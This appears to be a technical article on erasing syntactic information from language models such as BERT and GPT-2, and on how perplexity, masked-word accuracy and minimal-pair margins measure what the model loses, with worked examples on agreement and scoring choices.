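# Measuring the effect of erasing syntax from language models: perplexity, masked-word accuracy and minimal pairs

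## Erasing syntactic information and measuring what the model loses

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in context. GPT-style models predict each word from the words before it. Masked language models, the best known of which is Google's BERT, predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. Nobody gives these networks rules of grammar, yet their output is mostly grammatical, and researchers want to know what inside them is responsible. One approach, called erasure, is to remove syntactic information from the network's internal representations and then test what the network can no longer do. The readout is the behavioral measure that researchers take before and after the removal, and their conclusions depend a good deal on which one they choose.

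Much of this work tests whether a model uses hierarchical structure, the grouping of words into nested phrases, or relies only on left-to-right order. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, illustrate the difference with the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." The phrase "to the cabinet" sits inside a larger phrase, "the keys to the cabinet", whose head is "keys". An English verb agrees with the head of its subject, so the correct verb is "are". A model that made the verb agree with the most recent noun, "cabinet", would predict "is". To give "are" a higher probability than "is", a model has to keep track of the fact that "keys" is plural and heads the subject. A noun like "cabinet", which stands between the head of the subject and the verb and differs from the head in number, is called an attractor.

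Attractors are rare in ordinary text. Linzen and colleagues trained a small network to predict the verb's number from only the sequence of preceding nouns, and it got about 95 percent of the agreement cases in Wikipedia right. When the last intervening noun was an attractor, its error rate was 46 percent, close to chance. Correct verbs in everyday sentences are therefore weak evidence that a model uses syntactic structure.

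### What a probe can and cannot establish

A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a list of numbers, its hidden vector, and every layer computes a new version of that list. The standard small BERT has twelve layers and 768 numbers per token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from these vectors, such as whether a word is singular or plural, without changing the model. Most probes are linear, meaning they compare a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold. This is equivalent to drawing a flat boundary through the space of vectors.

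Probes can also target trees. The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, learns a matrix $B$ such that for any two words $i$ and $j$ in a sentence

$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \approx d_{ij},$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden vector of word $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between the two words in the sentence's parse tree. In the example sentence "keys" should come out one link from "are", and "cabinet" further away, although it is the nearer word on the page. Such probes recover syntactic links far better than a linear baseline does, but according to *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) they are biased toward linking neighboring words and do poorly on deeply nested structure.

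Even a perfect probe would not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Suppose that grammatical number is encoded along some direction of the vector, but that this direction has no effect on any later layer. The probe would succeed even though the information does not affect the model's predictions. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, call such an encoding spurious and one that the model uses functional. They argue that a property must be extractable for the model to use it, but that extractability is not enough to establish use.

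In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three syntax probes on each of 32 models and tested whether probe scores predicted accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each pair consisting of an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence. They found no significant relation over the whole benchmark. Of thirteen grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement (the choice between "himself" and "themselves", for instance) showed one, and they distrust even that result because a control probe with no syntactic content correlated strongly with one of the benchmark's tasks. Because the study compares models with each other, it cannot show that any single model ignores the syntax in its vectors. Showing that requires removing the syntax from the vectors.

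### Three methods of erasure

Most later work follows the procedure in *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), but with different erasers. The researcher collects hidden vectors for many tokens whose property is known, fits an eraser to them, applies the eraser at some layer while the model processes new text, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The effect of the property is defined as the difference between the model's predictions with and without the edit, a definition that *LIBERTy* (2026) still uses.

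*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. The method first trains a linear classifier to predict the property. For a two-class property, the classifier's weights form a single direction $w$, scaled here to length one. INLP removes that direction from every vector by replacing $x$ with $x - (x \cdot w)\,w$. The classifier is then useless, but a new one can often predict the property from some other direction. INLP therefore trains another classifier on the edited vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

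Mean projection erases information without training anything. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, take the average vector of each class and remove the direction that joins the two averages. They argue that INLP needs so many rounds because its usual classifier, a support vector machine, sets its boundary using the vectors at the edges of the two classes, and most of the others have no effect on it. The averages depend on every vector, although a few extreme ones can skew them.

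Least-squares concept erasure, which everyone calls by the acronym, arrived with *LEACE* (2023) and rests on a theorem. If all classes have the same mean vector, then no linear classifier achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function such as cross-entropy, and the converse holds too. This state is linear guardedness. Many edits equalize the means. LEACE is the affine one (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that moves the vectors least in mean squared distance:

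$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Here $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, $P$ projects onto the part of the rescaled space that correlates with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the part of $x$ that correlates with the property.

An appendix to the LEACE paper gives a four-point dataset that is small enough to work through by hand. We can call its two classes plural and singular. The first coordinate is 1 for half the points in each class and −1 for the other half, so on its own it carries no information about grammatical number. The second coordinate equals the first plus 1 for plurals and the first minus 1 for singulars.

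| | Plural tokens | Singular tokens | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | (1, 2), (−1, 0) | (1, 0), (−1, −2) | 0 |
| INLP, one round | (1.5, 1.5), (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5), (−1.5, −1.5) | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 0) | 3 |
| Mean projection | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | 1 |

The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so mean projection deletes the vertical coordinate, and each plural token then coincides with a singular one. Because the first coordinate partly predicts the second, LEACE sets the second equal to the first instead of to zero. This hides the class just as well with half the mean squared change to the points. INLP starts with the widest-margin boundary, the diagonal on which the two coordinates are equal, and projects all four points onto it. A threshold at 1 along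 that diagonal still classifies three of the four correctly, so a second round removes the diagonal too. This erases both coordinates, even though the first was unrelated to number.

That loss is collateral damage, and it also occurs in spaces with more than two dimensions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) erased 41 kinds of dependency label from BERT. Mean projection and LEACE each removed 41 directions. INLP removed 779 by their count (nineteen rounds of 41), although the space has only 768 dimensions.

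All three methods hide a property only from linear classifiers. After Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100 percent to 49 percent, but a small nonlinear network still predicted it with 85 percent accuracy. The model's layers after an edit are also nonlinear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the equal means hold for the data used to fit the eraser, but not necessarily for new text. So if a model's behavior doesn't change after erasure, the model may not have needed the property, or it may have recovered it in another way.

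### What researchers have erased

Elazar and colleagues erased six properties from BERT: coarse part of speech (12 classes, such as noun and verb), fine part of speech (45 classes), dependency label (41 grammatical relations, such as "subject"), named-entity type, whether a word begins a phrase, and whether it ends one. The LEACE paper describes erasing part of speech from every layer of several GPT-style models. Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number from BERT.

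Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, studied a more structural property: whether a word lies inside a relative clause, as "love" does in "The skater the officers love is happy." They flipped this property rather than erasing it. The masked verb in their test sentences (here "is") was always outside the relative clause, and they moved its vector across the classifiers' boundaries so that it encoded "inside". For comparison, they also moved the vector the other way, deeper into the "outside" region. Flipping has one advantage for a property like number. Every English noun is either singular or plural, so a vector with its number erased matches no noun in the model's training data, whereas a flipped vector is at least meant to encode a number that nouns can have.

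Most of these properties are labels on single words, not trees. Part of speech does not distinguish "keys" from "cabinet", since both are nouns. A dependency label marks "keys" as a subject but does not specify which verb it is the subject of. The phrase markers are brackets with no record of which opening bracket matches which closing one. Membership in a relative clause is hierarchical information, but only one bit of it, and Ravfogel and colleagues kept it to one bit by assuming that no relative clause sits inside another. More recent work is largely similar. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), the syntactic component to be removed is an average over sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, which is again a string of word labels.

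Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) came closest to erasing a tree in *H-Probes*. They found the subspaces that encode depth and distance in a tree and zeroed them out. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when they removed the same number of the model's main directions of variation. But the experiment tested how well the model could traverse small tree diagrams in the prompt from node to node, not how it handled sentence structure.

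### The readouts

Perplexity is the standard summary of how well a model predicts running text. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$,

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^{H}.$$

$H$ is the average surprise in bits. At three bits per token the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Because models cut text into tokens differently, some researchers instead divide the total bits by the text's length in bytes, which gives bits per byte. Three bits per token is 0.75 bits per byte if the average token is four bytes long.

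BERT does not predict from left to right, so its usual general readout is masked-word accuracy, the share of positions at which its top guess $\hat{w}_i$ is the original word:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat{w}_i = w_i].$$

Accuracy depends on whether the word is masked. Elazar and colleagues ran their experiments both ways. Before any erasure, BERT scored 57 percent with the word hidden and 94 percent with it visible, when the task is largely copying.

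Accuracy registers a change only when the top guess changes between right and wrong. Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the whole output distribution before the edit, $p$, with the distribution after it, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

summed over the vocabulary and averaged over positions. It is zero when nothing has moved. It measures how much the predictions changed and is silent on whether they got worse.

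Perplexity, accuracy and divergence all average over whatever words a text happens to contain. A minimal pair isolates one point of grammar: "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" against the same sentence with "is". Minimal-pair accuracy over a set $D$ of such pairs is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,\,s')\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[\log P(s) > \log P(s')\big],$$

with $s$ the grammatical sentence and $s'$ the ungrammatical one. Guessing scores 50 percent. For a masked model, which assigns no probability to a whole sentence, researchers mask each token in turn and add up the log probabilities. Some, as in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025), use a variant that takes the pieces of a word from left to right. Others skip the sentence score and compare only the critical words, asking whether $p(\textit{are})$ exceeds $p(\textit{is})$ in the gap.

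The comparison has to stay within the pair. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat the probability of a sentence as a product, roughly, of how likely anyone is to express that message and how likely they are to express it in that form. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, finds the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" more probable than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom have several moons to talk about. When both sentences carry the same message $m$, the factor $P(m)$ appears in both probabilities and cancels from the difference of their logarithms,

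$$\text{margin} = \log P(s) - \log P(s'),$$

leaving mainly the cost of the grammatical error.

The margin is more sensitive than accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct verb "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" 0.10, and after erasure 0.22 and 0.18. Accuracy does not change, since "are" is still more probable, but the margin (in natural logarithms) drops from 1.10 to 0.20. In the relative-clause study, Ravfogel and colleagues report the same information as an error probability, $P(\textit{is})/(P(\textit{is})+P(\textit{are}))$, which equals $1/(1+e^{\text{margin}})$ and rises from 0.25 to 0.45 in this example.

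Suppose a researcher erases dependency labels from BERT and masked-word accuracy falls. The model may have been using nested phrases to predict words. It could equally have been using the labels to predict whether a noun or a preposition comes next, which doesn't require a syntax tree, or the erasure may have damaged something unrelated. A smaller margin between "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" would look more like a loss of structure, but the margin would also shrink if the model had only lost the information that "keys" is plural. It is therefore unclear which change, in which measure, would show that the model had relied on hierarchical structure.

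## Why perplexity and minimal-pair accuracy can move independently

Perplexity averages over every token in a text, so each kind of word affects it in proportion to how often it occurs. To see this, sort the tokens into classes, for example verbs that agree with a subject, prepositions and punctuation marks. If class $c$ makes up a share $f_c$ of the text, and the model's average surprise on that class is $h_c$ bits, then

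$$H = \sum_c f_c\,h_c, \qquad \frac{\text{perplexity after erasure}}{\text{perplexity before}} = 2^{\,\sum_c f_c\,\Delta h_c},$$

where $\Delta h_c$ is the change in surprise on class $c$. Minimal-pair accuracy contains no such frequencies. The researcher chooses the sentences, and each pair counts as right or wrong according to the sign of its margin.

### Three cases

Suppose that one token in fifty is a verb whose form depends on its subject. Before erasure, the model gives the correct form a probability of 0.9 and the wrong form 0.1. After erasure, it gives each form 0.5. The surprisal of the correct form rises by 0.85 bits, from 0.15 to 1. Averaged over all tokens, the increase is 0.017 bits, which raises perplexity by about 1.2 percent, for example from 20 to 20.24. Accuracy on minimal pairs built around the same verbs falls from 100 percent to chance. For a masked model with the same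 probabilities, masked-word accuracy would drop by one percentage point, because the model would miss half of these verbs.

A perplexity rise of 1.2 percent is easy to detect with a large test corpus, but perplexity alone is not enough to identify its source. An erasure that lowered the probability of every token by about 1.2 percent of its value would raise perplexity by the same amount and change the outcome of hardly any minimal pairs. Hierarchical structure also matters at fewer tokens than agreement does. If the erasure lowers the probability only of verbs that follow an attractor, and these are one in twenty agreeing verbs, perplexity rises by 0.06 percent.

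In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) supplement perplexity with constructed sentence pairs because a model can lower its perplexity by learning which words often occur together or which events are plausible. They argue that this kind of knowledge lowers perplexity far more than knowledge of syntax does, since most sentences are simple and most words are predictable from their neighbors.

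Perplexity can also rise without changing minimal-pair accuracy. Suppose a grammatical sentence of ten tokens has a log probability of −30 bits and its ungrammatical partner has −34. Erasure lowers both by 10 bits, perhaps because it damaged information about vocabulary that both sentences depend on. The grammatical sentence's surprise rises from 3 bits per token to 4, so its perplexity doubles from 8 to 16. The margin is still 4 bits, so the model still gets the pair right.

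In a third case, the grammatical sentence's log probability stays at −30 bits and the ungrammatical one's rises from −34 to −30.5. Neither perplexity on the grammatical sentence nor accuracy changes, but the grammatical sentence goes from being 16 times as probable as the other to 1.4 times.

| What erasure does | Perplexity | Pair accuracy | Margin in bits | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
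| Agreement lost at one token in fifty | up 1.2% | 100% to 50% | 3.2 to 0 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Both sentences lose 10 bits | up 100% | no change | 4 to 4 | 0.06 to 0.06 |
| Ungrammatical sentence gains 3.5 bits | no change | no change | 4 to 0.5 | 0.06 to 0.41 |

When the average margin over many pairs shrinks, the effect on accuracy depends on how the loss is spread across the pairs. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 bits and a standard deviation of 2. About 98 percent of them are positive, so accuracy is about 98 percent. If erasure divides every margin by eight, the mean drops to 0.5 bits, but no margin changes sign, so accuracy alone would not reveal the loss. If erasure instead subtracts 3.5 bits from every margin, the mean is again 0.5 bits, but accuracy falls to 60 percent.

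These numbers are invented, but real models show similar divergences, both when researchers train them differently and when they damage individual components.

### Messages and errors

The second case assumed that general damage costs both sentences the same number of bits. The account by Hu and colleagues, in which the message cancels from a matched pair, gives a reason to expect something like this. In its full form, a writer either words a message $m$ grammatically ($g = 1$) or makes an error ($g = 0$), and the probability of a string $s$ sums over all the ways it could have arisen:

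$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m).$$

To simplify, they assume that every message has exactly one grammatical wording and every grammatical sentence exactly one message, so "Sam gave the children presents" and "Sam gave presents to the children" count as two messages. They also assume that errors are rare, with a probability $\varepsilon$ that depends little on the message, and that a writer can make an error in any of $K$ ways.

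Almost all the probability of a grammatical sentence comes from writers who meant its message and made no mistake, so $\log P(s) \approx \log P(m)$. An ungrammatical string $s'$ can arise only by mistake. If it is one error away from $s$, and no other grammatical sentence is as close, then $\log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log(\varepsilon/K)$. Subtracting one from the other removes the message:

$$\text{margin} \approx \log \frac{K}{\varepsilon}.$$

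When other grammatical sentences are equally close to $s'$, their messages contribute to its probability as well. Writing $P(\mathcal{M}_1)$ for the total probability of all messages whose correct wording is one error away from $s'$, the margin becomes

$$\text{margin} \approx \log \frac{K}{\varepsilon} - \log \frac{P(\mathcal{M}_1)}{P(m)}.$$

The extra term explains GPT-2's difficulty with "The moons emerge". "The moon emerge" is one error away from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges". Suppose that $\varepsilon/K$ is one in 1,000 and that people write about the moon 5,000 times as often as about several moons. Then "The moon emerge" is about five times as probable as "The moons emerge". It is still about 1,000 times less probable than "The moon emerges", because those two strings share their most likely message. So a pair can be badly matched even if its strings differ by only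 one letter.

The same formulas separate two kinds of damage. An erasure that makes a model worse at predicting what people write about lowers $P(m)$, which cancels out of the margin, leaving it unchanged. An erasure that makes the model give agreement errors more probability raises $\varepsilon$. The grammatical sentence has probability $(1-\varepsilon)P(m)$, so if $\varepsilon$ goes from 0.001 to 0.1, it loses only 0.15 bits, which raises perplexity by about 1 percent over a ten-token sentence. The margin shrinks by 6.6 bits.

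Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs. They used GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for English, and Chinese versions of both model families for Chinese.

If the probability of a pair's shared message affects both sentences, their log probabilities should rise and fall together from pair to pair. Hu and colleagues found a strong correlation in both languages. The correlation should also weaken as the two sentences differ more in meaning, and it generally did when they measured that difference by the distance between sentence embeddings (vectors that summarize what a sentence means).

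Their second prediction is that the models' margins should be larger when people rate the two sentences further apart. If the message cancels, the margin reflects only the penalty for the error, and the same penalty should lower human ratings. They tested this on existing seven-point acceptability ratings of sentences from linguistics articles and a Chinese syntax textbook, discarding pairs whose wording differed too much. The margins did tend to be larger when the ratings were further apart. In English, this relation weakened for less closely matched pairs, as predicted. They found no clear evidence of that in Chinese, possibly because the Chinese embedding model was poorer.

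The third prediction is that probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs are broken up and all the sentences pooled, because messages differ so much in probability. Suppose an error lowers a sentence's log probability by 10 bits, while the log probability of messages has a standard deviation of 15 bits. In matched pairs, the grammatical sentence is always more probable, by 10 bits. If we instead draw a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence at random, and the log probabilities of messages follow a bell curve, the grammatical one is more probable only 68 percent of the time. This figure is known as the area under the ROC curve, and 0.5 is guessing. In the actual data it never exceeded 0.75 with any of the five scoring formulas Hu and colleagues tried, some of which correct for length or word frequency. Accuracy on the pairs themselves was about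 80 percent.

That gap is modest, and minimal pairs don't solve every problem. But it does rule out measuring erasure by comparing perplexity on a collection of grammatical sentences with perplexity on an unrelated collection of ungrammatical ones. The difference would depend heavily on what the sentences were about.

### The dispute over probability and grammaticality

Linguists have distinguished grammaticality from probability since at least 1957, when Noam Chomsky gave "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an example of an improbable but grammatical sentence. Ungrammatical sentences can also be likely. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake, and Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* that people almost certainly produce it more often than many correct sentences with unusual meanings.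 The linguist Roni Katzir has called the distinction "entirely foreign" to language models, which learn only what is likely.

In 2024, Evelina Leivada and coauthors tested whether a sentence's probability reflects its grammaticality. If it did, they argued, grammatical sentences should fall above some probability threshold and ungrammatical ones below it. Instead, the probabilities of the two groups overlapped heavily. People can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a comparison sentence isn't judging grammaticality the way people do.

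No probability threshold could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, however good the model. Marvin and Linzen noted that there are infinitely many grammatical sentences. Their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so for any ungrammatical sentence, some grammatical sentences must be less probable. Hu and colleagues add that their account predicts this overlap even for a model that has learned the grammar. They also reject the demand for identical tests because they think an evaluation should suit the system being evaluated.

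Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) challenged the minimal pairs themselves in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending in four ways. "Cold beer" is merely less frequent, "water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is odd but possible, and "cold laptops" makes no sense as a drink. If low probability marked ungrammaticality, "water cold" should have caused the largest rise in surprisal.

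In seven of eight models, the ungrammatical endings were not statistically significantly more surprising than the odd ones. In the eighth, a version of DeepSeek-R1, the odd endings were more surprising. The nonsensical endings were more surprising than the ungrammatical ones in all eight. Leivada and colleagues compare the usual inference to watching a diner grimace and concluding that the dish has too much salt, which works only if salt is the one thing that varies.

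The two sentences in a minimal pair should differ only in grammar. "Cold laptops" expresses a different and far rarer message than "cold water", so it should be improbable under Hu and colleagues' account. Leivada and colleagues' experiment is good evidence against inferring ungrammaticality from low probability when the cause is unknown, but much weaker evidence against measuring probability in controlled minimal pairs. The experiment also covers just one kind of grammatical violation, and Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that "water cold" follows the normal word order of Spanish and other languages that their multilingual models may have learned.

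Erasure experiments can easily score plausibility pairs, such as "cold water" and "cold laptops", alongside grammatical pairs, such as "are" and "is". If an edit shrinks the plausibility margin just as much as the grammatical one, it has probably flattened the model's predictions in general, and a claim about syntax would need other support.

### Grammaticality in the hidden vectors

Two studies from 2026 looked for grammaticality in the hidden vectors rather than in the output probabilities. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) averaged the final-layer vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately. As a probe, they used the direction joining the two averages, which is the direction mean projection would delete. They fitted the probe to examples from the linguistics literature and tested it on BLiMP. It beat a probe fitted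 to shuffled labels on 94 percent of BLiMP's 67 sets in Qwen3-14B, the largest of the 25 models, and on 13 percent in the smallest, which has 14 million parameters.

Such a probe might be detecting only how probable a sentence is. To test this, Li and Kim refitted it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, where a probe that detected only probability would do badly. Average accuracy fell by no more than 3.19 percentage points in any model.

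Wang and colleagues trained a different linear probe on 50,000 ordinary sentences and on corrupted copies made by randomly inserting, deleting or shuffling tokens. The probe distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than log probability per token did on three English benchmarks. It did worse than probability on sentences that differed only in plausibility, as a detector of grammar should. The rank correlation between its scores and log probability ranged from 0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and benchmark.

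Probability was sometimes more accurate than a probe. On Wang and colleagues' Dutch minimal pairs, it was more accurate than the English-trained probe in all four models they tried. Li and Kim scored pairs both ways and found that their probe was up to 13 points less accurate than probability in some models, mostly small ones, and up to 7 points more accurate in others, mostly large ones. The probe did better on some grammatical phenomena in nearly every model, and probability did better on others. Li and Kim conclude that grammatical information in the vectors need not reach the output, and that probability alone may underestimate what a model represents.

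After erasure, minimal-pair accuracy can fall to chance even if the hidden vectors still separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, so the fall is not evidence that the information is gone. Probability is still a suitable measure for erasure experiments, because their aim is to learn what the model uses. Probing results that show the separation leave open whether the model relies on it. Erasing the grammaticality label from the hidden vectors and then measuring the probability margin between the sentences in each pair would test this directly.

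### How scoring changes the result

Researchers who agree to use minimal pairs still have to decide how to score them. In a GPT-style model the log probability of a sentence is a sum over its tokens, so for two sentences of equal length the margin is a sum as well:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_t \big[\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t}) - \log p(w'_t \mid w'_{<t})\big].$$

"The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and its partner with "is" are identical up to the verb, so the words before the verb add nothing to the margin. The whole-sentence margin is therefore the sum of the margins at the verb and over "on the table".

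Comparing whole sentences can be misleading when they differ before the word being tested. A negative polarity item like "ever" needs a licensor, such as a negation. Marvin and Linzen paired "No students have ever lived here" with the ungrammatical "Most students have ever lived here" and compared the probabilities of the whole sentences. Their LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, got 40 percent of such pairs right, which is worse than guessing. A word-by-word analysis suggested that it did distinguish the two sentences correctly at "ever". But the rest of the ungrammatical sentence scored higher, probably because of common word combinations, and this outweighed the difference at "ever". A simple model based on counts of short word sequences got 6 percent right, presumably because "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students".

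Suppose the opening contributes −3 bits to the margin and "ever" contributes +2, for a total of −1. An erasure that removed the model's knowledge of polarity would lower the total to −3, and accuracy on the pair would stay at zero. An erasure that only made the model's estimates of the opening words' frequencies less precise, reducing their contribution to −1, would raise the total to +1. Accuracy would then improve even though nothing about polarity had changed. Comparing the probability of "ever" in the two contexts avoids both errors. However, Marvin and Linzen point out that scoring a single word works only if the violation appears at that word and everything needed to detect it comes earlier.

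The choice of verb matters for agreement. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) compares two ways of scoring a whole list of verbs in the same gap. The equally weighted score is the share of verbs for which the correct form is more probable than the wrong one. The model-weighted score adds up the probability of all the correct forms and divides by the probability of all forms on the list:

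$$\text{model-weighted score} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} p(\ell_+)}{\sum_{\ell} \big[p(\ell_+) + p(\ell_-)\big]},$$

where $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the correct and incorrect forms of verb $\ell$. Four models did well on the model-weighted score, but on verbs that they found unlikely, scores fell by up to 40 percent.

The equally weighted and model-weighted scores can differ widely. For example, if a model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" 0.05, "hang" 0.004 and "hangs" 0.003, and "rust" 0.0001 and "rusts" 0.0002, the equally weighted score is two out of three and the model-weighted score is about 85 percent. If erasure then swaps the probabilities of "hang" and "hangs", the equally weighted score drops to one out of three, while the model-weighted score stays at about 85 percent. Minimal pairs were meant to avoid perplexity's dependence on a few common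 words, but weighting by probability brings it back. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a study of which parts of a model carry out a task, pools probability over about 1,100 verb pairs. Its result therefore depends less on any one verb than a test of "is" against "are" does, but common verbs will still dominate the total.

Accuracy, error probability and margin also respond differently to the same change. When a margin falls from 10 bits to 6, accuracy doesn't change and error probability rises only from 0.001 to 0.015, although the ratio between the two sentences' probabilities has shrunk sixteenfold. When a margin falls from 2 bits to −2, error probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Error probability therefore mostly reflects changes in pairs that were close to begin with. The average margin reflects changes in all pairs, but a few pairs with a very improbable ungrammatical sentence can dominate it.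 Reporting the distribution of margins avoids having to choose between the two measures.

For masked models, the usual whole-sentence score is the pseudo-log-likelihood,

$$\mathrm{PLL}(s) = \sum_t \log p(w_t \mid s_{\setminus t}),$$

where $s_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence with token $t$ masked. It is not the log of a true probability, and it counts agreement more than once. With "keys" masked and "are" visible, the verb helps the model choose "keys" over "key". An erasure could ruin the prediction of the verb from the noun and leave the prediction of the noun from the verb intact, and the total would blend the two. Comparing only "are" and "is" in the gap solves this, but a masked model can also use the words to the right. If the sentence continues "on their hooks", the word "their" suggests a plural subject without any help from "keys".

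Words that the tokenizer splits into pieces cause a related problem. When the researcher masks one piece, the others remain visible and often make it easy to predict, so a rare word can receive a very high score. The left-to-right variant also masks the later pieces of the word, which removes most of this advantage.

The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for word frequency by subtracting each token's overall log frequency from its log probability in context, then dividing the total by the number of tokens. Hu and colleagues found that SLOR and the average log probability per token separated unpaired sentences better than their other three formulas. The benefit of correcting for frequency is less clear for agreement pairs. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM was right on every simple agreement pair with "is" or "are" but on only 60 percent of those with "swims", and a frequency correction did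 not significantly improve its overall performance in preliminary tests. In an erasure experiment, a correction based on fixed word frequencies shifts each pair's margin by the same amount before and after the edit. It can change accuracy by changing which margins are positive, but apart from the division by length, it doesn't affect how much the edit changes each margin.

Unequal token counts are more dangerous, because they can make general damage look like a loss of grammar. Suppose a tokenizer keeps "swim" whole but splits "swims" into "swim" and "s". A researcher who compares only the next token can't tell the two verbs apart, since both begin with "swim". If the researcher compares whole sentences instead, general damage lowers the longer sentence's score more. Suppose the grammatical sentence, with "swims", has 11 tokens and a log probability of −33 bits, and the ungrammatical one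 has 10 tokens and −33.5 bits. An erasure that lowers the log probability of every token by exactly one bit, without affecting agreement, changes the totals to −44 and −43.5, so the model now gets the pair wrong. Averages per token keep the original order, at −3.00 against −3.35 before the erasure and −4.00 against −4.35 after, but they are biased too, since an extra token that is easy to predict raises the average. It is safer to discard any pair whose sentences differ in token count.

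## What agreement, negative polarity and filler-gap tests require of a model

A minimal pair is evidence about hierarchical structure only if a model that ignored structure would get it wrong. Many published pairs don't meet this condition because a rule about word order or about which words tend to occur together also picks out the grammatical sentence. Accuracy on such pairs can stay high even after an erasure has removed all information about phrase structure. It can also fall because the erasure damaged information used only to apply such a rule.

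### Agreement

A model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun, instead of the head of its subject, would fail on "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." A model that used the first noun in the sentence would get this sentence right, along with many others that contain an attractor, because English sentences often begin with their subject. Marvin and Linzen's collection has pairs on which each rule fails. In this table, the verb under test is in italics.

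| Sentence | Nearest noun | First noun |
|---|---|---|
| The author *laughs* | right | right |
| The farmer near the parents *smiles* | wrong | right |
| The bankers knew the officer *smiles* | right | wrong |
| The farmer that the parents love *swims* | wrong | right |
| The farmer that the parents *love* swims | right | wrong |

No sentence in the table makes both rules fail, but it is easy to write one that does. In "The bankers knew the officer near the parents smiles", the first noun and the noun nearest the verb are both plural, but the verb is singular.

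The error rate also depends on the kind of phrase that holds the attractor. Linzen and colleagues took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and trained a small LSTM to predict the verb's number from the words before it. It was wrong less than 1 percent of the time overall. With a single attractor, the error rate was 3.2 percent if there was no relative clause, 9.9 percent if the attractor was in a relative clause introduced by a word like "that", and 25 percent if that word was missing, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill". A network trained only to predict the next word, rather than the verb's number, did worse than chance on the harder cases.

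A score below chance is informative because a model with no information about number would be right about half the time. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM language model was right on 50 percent of the pairs that test the main verb after an object relative clause ("The farmer that the parents love swims"), where people got 85 percent, but that average included a score far below chance. Accuracy was 83 percent when the main and embedded subjects were both singular, 50 percent when both were plural, 51 percent when only the embedded subject was plural, and 18 percent when only the main subject was plural. The model was partly following the nearer noun and partly favoring singular verbs.

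If a model scores 100 percent on sentences with two nouns before erasure, at least three kinds of loss could bring it down to the same average accuracy.

| Subject, nearer noun | Number lost, model guesses | Number lost, verb always singular | Structure lost, verb follows nearer noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Singular, plural | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Plural, singular | 50% | 0% | 0% |
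| Plural, plural | 50% | 0% | 100% |
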